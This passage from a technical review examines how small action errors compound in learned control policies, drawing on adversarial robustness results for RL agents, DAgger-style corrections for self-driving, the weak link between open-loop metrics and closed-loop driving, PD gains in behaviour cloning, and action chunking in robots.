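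Hopper remains difficult to defend. With the best defence, the agent earned a reward of only 1,487 under attack and 2,617 without an attack, while the agent trained with the penalty alone earned 3,555 without an attack. Even these figures are somewhat optimistic, because Andam and colleagues chose the reported agents partly by how well they withstood the attacks and left the worst quarter of episodes out of the averages.

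### When an attack finds nothing

The reward an agent earns under an attack is an upper limit on its worst-case reward, because a better attack could lower it. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues tried the robust Sarsa attack with and without the part of its training that prevents jumps in the value estimate. Without that part, a Hopper agent trained with the penalty earned 3,643, slightly more than with no attack, so the agent looked unaffected. With it, the same agent earned 1,403.

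A certificate can prove that an agent is robust, but a missing certificate does not prove that it is vulnerable. Zhang and colleagues certified every action of one Pong agent but none of the actions of another, which they trained with a different version of the penalty. Both agents won every point under a gradient-based attack that could change each pixel by one grey level. The uncertified agent may be as safe as the certified one, or a stronger attack may defeat it.

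Lost reward also does not measure how far the states drifted. For example, these attackers gain nothing by pushing Ant sideways, because that does not lower its reward. An attacker searching for the worst drift would need a different objective, such as maximizing the distance between the attacked robot and an undisturbed copy at the same step.

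## Action error and task success in robots and vehicles

Engineers have no undisturbed copy of a real robot to compare with, but they can measure how closely a policy's actions match a human's on recorded data. They can then let the policy drive and see whether a small error on the recordings predicts success. Often it doesn't, and builders of driving networks have known one reason since the 1980s.

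### Teaching a vehicle to recover

In 1989 Dean Pomerleau described ALVINN, a neural network that steered a van from camera images. Recordings of careful driving contain few images of a vehicle that has strayed from the middle of the road, so a network trained on them doesn't learn how to get back. Pomerleau trained the first version on computer-generated images that showed the road from many positions. For later versions he shifted and rotated real images to show the road as it would look if the van were off centre, and paired each image with the steering that would bring the van back.

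Mariusz Bojarski and colleagues at Nvidia used the same idea in 2016, adding cameras to the left and right of the central one. On a typical drive in New Jersey, excluding lane changes and turns onto other roads, their car steered itself about 98% of the time. They counted each human takeover as six seconds, so 98% means roughly one takeover every five minutes. They did not test a network trained without the off-centre images on these drives, so the results do not show how much those images helped.

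Shifted images also have flaws that a network can exploit. Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, redrew real images from positions up to 4 m away and found that the distortions grew with the shift. The policy learned to infer the right action from these distortions, which a real camera doesn't produce. They also trained policies on video generated by a neural network. To label the off-course states, a second network was given the human driver's position a few seconds later and planned a path back to it. A policy trained only on recordings had the lowest prediction error but failed the simulated driving tests. The policies trained on simulated video ran in a driver-assistance system in real cars.

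*DAgger*, which Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell published in 2011, collects off-course states by running the learner. After each round of expert labels, the learner trains again on all the data so far. The error rate p is then measured on states the learner reaches, so the earlier bound kTp applies if a single mistake adds at most k to the total loss. In a kart-racing game, a cloned driver kept falling off the track no matter how many laps of expert data it trained on, while a DAgger driver stopped falling after 15 rounds. In 2013 Ross and others used the method to teach a real quadrotor to fly between trees.

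A recent simulation shows which failures such corrections remove. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Lao Siji*, adapted openpilot, a driver-assistance model already in use on real roads, and tested it in 433 simulated scenes reconstructed from real streets. They counted the scenes in which it scored zero:

| Training | Left the road or route | Hit the vehicle in front | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
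| Original model | 132 | 38 | 77 |
| Human recordings, some redrawn from displaced positions | 56 | 15 | 20 |
| With corrections on its own states added | 16 | 15 | 4 |

The corrections covered the car's path but not its braking. Failures to stay on the road or route fell by more than two thirds, while collisions with the vehicle in front stayed at 15. When Gao and colleagues removed the correction samples, performance fell almost to the level of training on recordings. In *RoG-DAgger* (2026), training a model on its own runs also raised its driving score by 5.3 points on Bench2Drive, a simulated driving test.

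### Does a small prediction error mean good driving?

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 steering networks and tested them in CARLA, a simulator of city driving. They compared each network's squared steering error on recorded drives with the share of 25 trips it completed. The correlation between the two had a magnitude of only 0.39 for the better half of the networks in an unfamiliar town.

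That figure came from recordings by a forward-facing camera on a car that an expert drove normally. Disturbing the expert's steering during the recordings raised it to 0.54, and adding cameras that faced 30 degrees left and right raised it to 0.77. Both changes make the test views more like those from a car that has strayed, which suggests that many failures began from such positions.

Another result from Codevilla and colleagues fits this explanation less well. They added up steering errors over successive frames, so that errors in the same direction accumulated. This measure should detect persistent errors, which do the most damage in the faulty compass example, but it predicted success no better than the absolute error on single frames. They also compared two networks with similar errors. One completed most trips, and the other crashed on every one, typically by turning at the wrong moment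 or in the wrong direction. Such a crash comes from one large mistake rather than a small error that grew, so a low correlation between action error and success does not by itself measure drift.

The nuPlan benchmark takes its roads and traffic from real recordings but simulates the car under test. In 2023, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, compared planners on 1,118 of its 15-second scenarios. The open-loop score measures how well a plan matches the human's next eight seconds, and the closed-loop scores measure the driving itself:

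| Planner | Open-loop score | Closed loop, replayed traffic | Closed loop, reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rules for following a lane and the car ahead | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| Learned planner | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| Rules, choosing between 15 simulated plans | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| The same, with a learned correction after two seconds | 84 | 93 | 92 |

In one scenario the learned planner's errors began to compound after half a second, and the car eventually left the road. But drift cannot explain the last two rows. The controller uses only the first two seconds of each plan, so changing the rest doubled the open-loop score without changing how the car drove. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) warns that the simulated traffic follows rules much like those of the simplest planner, which may favour it. That planner did equally well with replayed traffic, though, so the advantage was probably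 small.

*Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) tested 82 models on longer routes in the CARLA simulator. Two error measures that had done fairly well in 2018 had correlations of only 0.22 and 0.56 with the driving score. Giving more weight to errors where the model was uncertain raised the correlation to 0.69. Some of the models were variants of the same networks, so they are not 82 independent tests.

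Some open-loop scores predict closed-loop driving much better than others. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used published results to compare open-loop scores with driving scores on Bench2Drive, a benchmark that uses the CARLA simulator. They report a rank correlation of −0.36 between distance from the human's path and driving score across seven methods, although the seven pairs they list give −0.14. The correlation was 0.90 across eight methods for a score from the NAVSIM benchmark that includes collisions, leaving the road and progress. Those methods differ in their sensors, networks and training data as well as in planning. One possible reason they give for the imperfect correlation is that a car driving slightly too slowly can miss a green light and eventually run out of time.

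Improving a planner's open-loop score can make its closed-loop driving worse. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Benchmark*, adapted a published planner to a Toyota research vehicle, using recordings from real streets. Standard further training raised its open-loop score from 0.698 to 0.809, but in closed-loop drives through video generated by a learned model, its success rate fell from 82.2% to 78.1% and its collision rate rose from 4.4% to 12.2%. The training score was calculated over each whole plan, so a wrong speed at the start barely affected it. The car executes only the start of each plan before replanning, so it repeated the speed error with each new plan.

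Zhu and colleagues then fed the planner the speed and position that its own actions would have produced, while keeping the recorded camera images. Training on these runs raised the success rate to 95.2%, about as much as training with newly generated video did. Over a few seconds, most of the harmful feedback therefore seems to have come through the car's own motion rather than changes in the camera images.

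The comparison in *Lao Siji* tentatively supports the same conclusion. WA-JEPA, a planner trained without closed-loop practice, scored higher than Lao Siji on NAVSIM (91.7 against 88.7) but much lower in AlpaSim (0.331 against 0.907), the simulator where Lao Siji had trained. In HUGSIM, where neither had trained, they scored 0.461 and 0.460, so some of the gap in AlpaSim may reflect Lao Siji's familiarity with that simulator.

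### Tests on real vehicles

*ChauffeurNet* (2018) compared a planner trained only on ordinary driving recordings with one also trained on disturbed paths. The planner trained with disturbed paths made larger errors on recordings but drove far better in simulation. It was the only one of the two to drive a real car, where it behaved as it had in simulation. The paper provides videos of several road runs but no success rate.

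Tampuu, Aidla and colleagues (2022), in *LiDAR-as-Camera for End-to-End Driving*, tested steering networks on recordings and in a full-size Lexus. The networks steered the car along 4.3 km of a narrow rally road in both directions, at 80% of a human driver's speed, while a safety driver took over whenever the car seemed in danger. The smoothness of a network's steering predictions on the recordings was about as good a guide to its real driving as their average error.

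They also measured the car's position to within centimetres. With one camera-based network, the car was on average 23 cm from a human driver's path and more than a metre away less than 1% of the time. The safety driver intervened twice in 8.5 km. This is direct evidence that drift stayed small on that road, but the interventions cut short the drift that might have grown largest. A second network of the same kind needed four interventions in 8.4 km, but these counts are too small to tell which network was better.

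Aich and colleagues tested their uncertainty-weighted error on small remote-controlled cars. It was the best predictor of success in short tests with traffic lights and crossing toys, but ordinary action error was a better predictor of the driving score on longer outdoor routes.

| Study | Where the policy drove |
|---|---|
| Codevilla and colleagues | CARLA simulator |
| Dauner and colleagues | Simulation based on real recordings |
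| Aich and colleagues | CARLA and small physical cars |
| Wang, Jiang and colleagues | CARLA, from published results |
| Zhu and colleagues | Video from a learned model |
| Gao and colleagues | Simulated views of real streets |
| Tampuu and colleagues | Full-size car |

### The spring and damper inside a robot arm

Many robot policies output a target position for each joint instead of a motor torque. A *PD controller* then pulls the joint towards the target like a spring and resists its motion like a damper. The spring's stiffness K_p and the damping K_d are its *gains*. For a joint at position q with target a, and q̇ for its speed,

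torque = K_p(a − q) − K_d q̇ + gravity compensation

In April 2026, Junghoon Seo, in *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control*, analysed how these gains affect a cloned policy. Let e be the joint's distance from the expert's path and ξ the difference between the policy's target and the expert's at the same moment. For small deviations,

M ë = −K_p e − K_d ė + K_p ξ

where M is the joint's inertia and the dots stand for rates of change. K_p appears twice, so a stiffer spring pulls the joint back harder but also passes on more of the policy's error.

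If the errors are random and independent from moment to moment, with intensity σ², the variance of a single joint's position settles at

σ²K_p / (2K_d)

A soft, heavily damped joint responds slowly to each target, which averages out many errors. Halving the stiffness or doubling the damping halves the variance in the joint's position.

For a run of T steps with n joints, Seo bounds the probability that the drift ever reaches r:

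P ≤ 2n(T + 1) exp(−r² / [2nΓ(L + s)])

L is the policy's squared error on held-out demonstrations, and s allows for a larger error when the robot runs the policy. Γ measures how strongly the controller turns action errors into position errors. To calculate it, Seo squares the effect of a one-step error on the position at each later step and adds up the squares. A policy with a larger L can therefore have a better bound if its controller has a smaller Γ.

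Seo first tested the theory on a simulated joint with errors of standard deviation 1. With K_p = 50 and K_d = 40, 1% of 50,000 one-second runs deviated by 0.3 or more, compared with 75% with K_p = 100 and K_d = 20. The first setting, which made the joint softer, also made it recover more slowly. It kept 97.4% of a deviation per step, while the second kept 81.9%, so recovery rate alone would have ranked the two settings in the wrong order. For deviations of 0.3, the formula gives a probability above 1 for both settings, so it can rank them but can't estimate how often they fail.

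The second test trained policies for a simulated arm that picks up a can, with three training runs for each setting. Here a failure means that the combined joint error exceeded 4.6:

| Stiffness | Damping ratio | Error on held-out demonstrations | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.0 | 0.679 | 0% |
| 200 | 2.0 | 0.382 | 1.3% |
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.714 | 21.3% |
| 200 | 0.5 | 0.270 | 89.3% |

The policy with the smallest prediction error drifted most. The arm could stay within the limit and still fail to pick up the can. Even in the best setting, the peak joint error averaged 2.75. The result agrees with Bronars, Park and Agrawal's earlier finding that soft, heavily damped gains suit behaviour cloning. Neither of Seo's tests used a physical robot.

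The bound depends heavily on the assumption that errors are independent. If ξ stays constant, the joint comes to rest where K_p e = K_p ξ, so e = ξ whatever the gains. Soft gains therefore reduce the effect of jitter but not of a persistent bias. The variable ξ also includes the policy's response to its own drift, which can keep pushing in one direction. Seo justifies s with a standard statistical argument, but such arguments cover only new data of the same kind as the training data, and a robot that has drifted faces different states. The bound therefore assumes that s still holds after drift, which is the hardest part of the problem.

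### Why robots act without looking

A robot executing an action chunk cannot react until the chunk ends, yet action chunks often improve performance. One explanation is that they limit drift, and the earlier theory proves that they can when the dynamics are stable. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, August 2026) tested a different explanation, that human demonstrators act on remembered information that the policy cannot see.

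Their policies took two camera frames as input, predicted 15 actions and executed a chunk of between one and 15 of them before taking new frames. When the demonstrations came from people, chunks of intermediate length worked best in all four simulated tasks. When they came from a program or trained policy that used only information available to the learner, executing one action at a time was best or close to it. Adding pauses and repeated movements to the program's behaviour made longer chunks work better again. Two frames of a pause don't show how long the robot has already waited, so it may wait forever. Executing a longer chunk gets it past the pause.

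Zeng and colleagues then tried to reduce compounding errors directly in a furniture assembly task. With only 100 demonstrations from the program, the best number of actions to execute at a time was four, as expected if chunks limit drift. From 200 to 1,000 demonstrations, more data moved the best number only slightly towards one. They also ran three rounds of a DAgger variant, each adding 40 corrections, in which a person marks where each failed run went wrong and the expert takes over from there. The best number changed slightly for the demonstrator without memory and not noticeably for the one with memory.

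Other work still supports a role for drift. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* found that action chunks helped in a tool-hanging task even though the demonstrator used no memory. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the learner had too little data, or that the demonstrator succeeded only about 70% of the time, and keeping only the successful runs could make its actions appear to depend on the past. They did not test either suggestion on that task. Their own experiments measure success, not drift, and compounding errors could lower success at every chunk length without changing which length is best. Both explanations can be right, with drift mattering more when data are scarce.

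If missing memory is the problem, showing the policy more of the past should help. Zeng and colleagues tested this with a physical two-armed robot that had to tip a single pill out of a bottle or slide a slip of paper into a tight bag. Each entry is the number of successes in 20 trials:

| Task | Frames seen | 2 actions executed | 4 actions executed | 8 actions executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pill | 2 | 10 | 12 | 15 |
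| Pill | 8 | 18 | 16 | 12 |
| Paper | 2 | 12 | 8 | 16 |
| Paper | 8 | 17 | 14 | 11 |

With eight frames, the robot did best when it took a new observation after two actions. The rise from 10 to 18 on the pill task is unlikely to be due to chance, but the best results with two frames (15) and eight frames (18) are too close to show which is better. With 12 frames, the best result on each task was 15 of 20.

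### Failures that look like drift

A vehicle may leave the road because small errors built up or because its images arrived late. Suppose that x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t), where x is the deviation from the intended path and u is the correction, and the policy is u = −0.8x. With current readings, each step removes 80% of any deviation. If the readings arrive two steps late, the vehicle swings from side to side, and the swings grow by about 8% per step. The policy gives the right action for every reading it receives, so a test on recordings would find no error.

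Speed has a similar effect, because a faster car travels further during the same delay. In *Combating the effects of speed and delays in end-to-end self-driving* (2023), small physical cars drove much better at the speed of their training data than at other speeds. Networks trained on slow driving turned too late at high speed and ended up at the outside wall, while those trained on fast driving cut corners at low speed. A car may also fail to follow a plan that looks accurate. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) notes that training can reward planned points for being close to a human's path even when a controller cannot easily drive through them.

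Unfamiliar scenes can cause failure without any earlier drift. Tampuu and colleagues trained their networks on data from spring to autumn and then tested them on snow, so the scene was unfamiliar from the first frame. The networks that used laser scans drove between 226 and 425 m per intervention, down from about 4,000 m. Camera-based networks steered off the road immediately, although a software fault had also swapped their colour channels.

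A network can also rely on a clue that disappears once it drives. Zhu and colleagues found that their planner predicted the human's braking from the car's current deceleration. On recordings, deceleration predicts further braking very well, but when the planner is in control, nobody else has begun to brake. They therefore hid the deceleration reading in half of the training examples and added noise to it in the rest.

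Road tests include all these effects at once. They can show how often a complete system fails on the roads and in the conditions tested, but an intervention count does not identify the causes. To isolate drift, engineers could add a small, known steering error on randomly chosen passes over the same road and compare the car's position on those passes with its position on the others. The delay, the weather and the network's memory would then be much the same in both groups, but the result would apply only to that car, that road and that kind of error.
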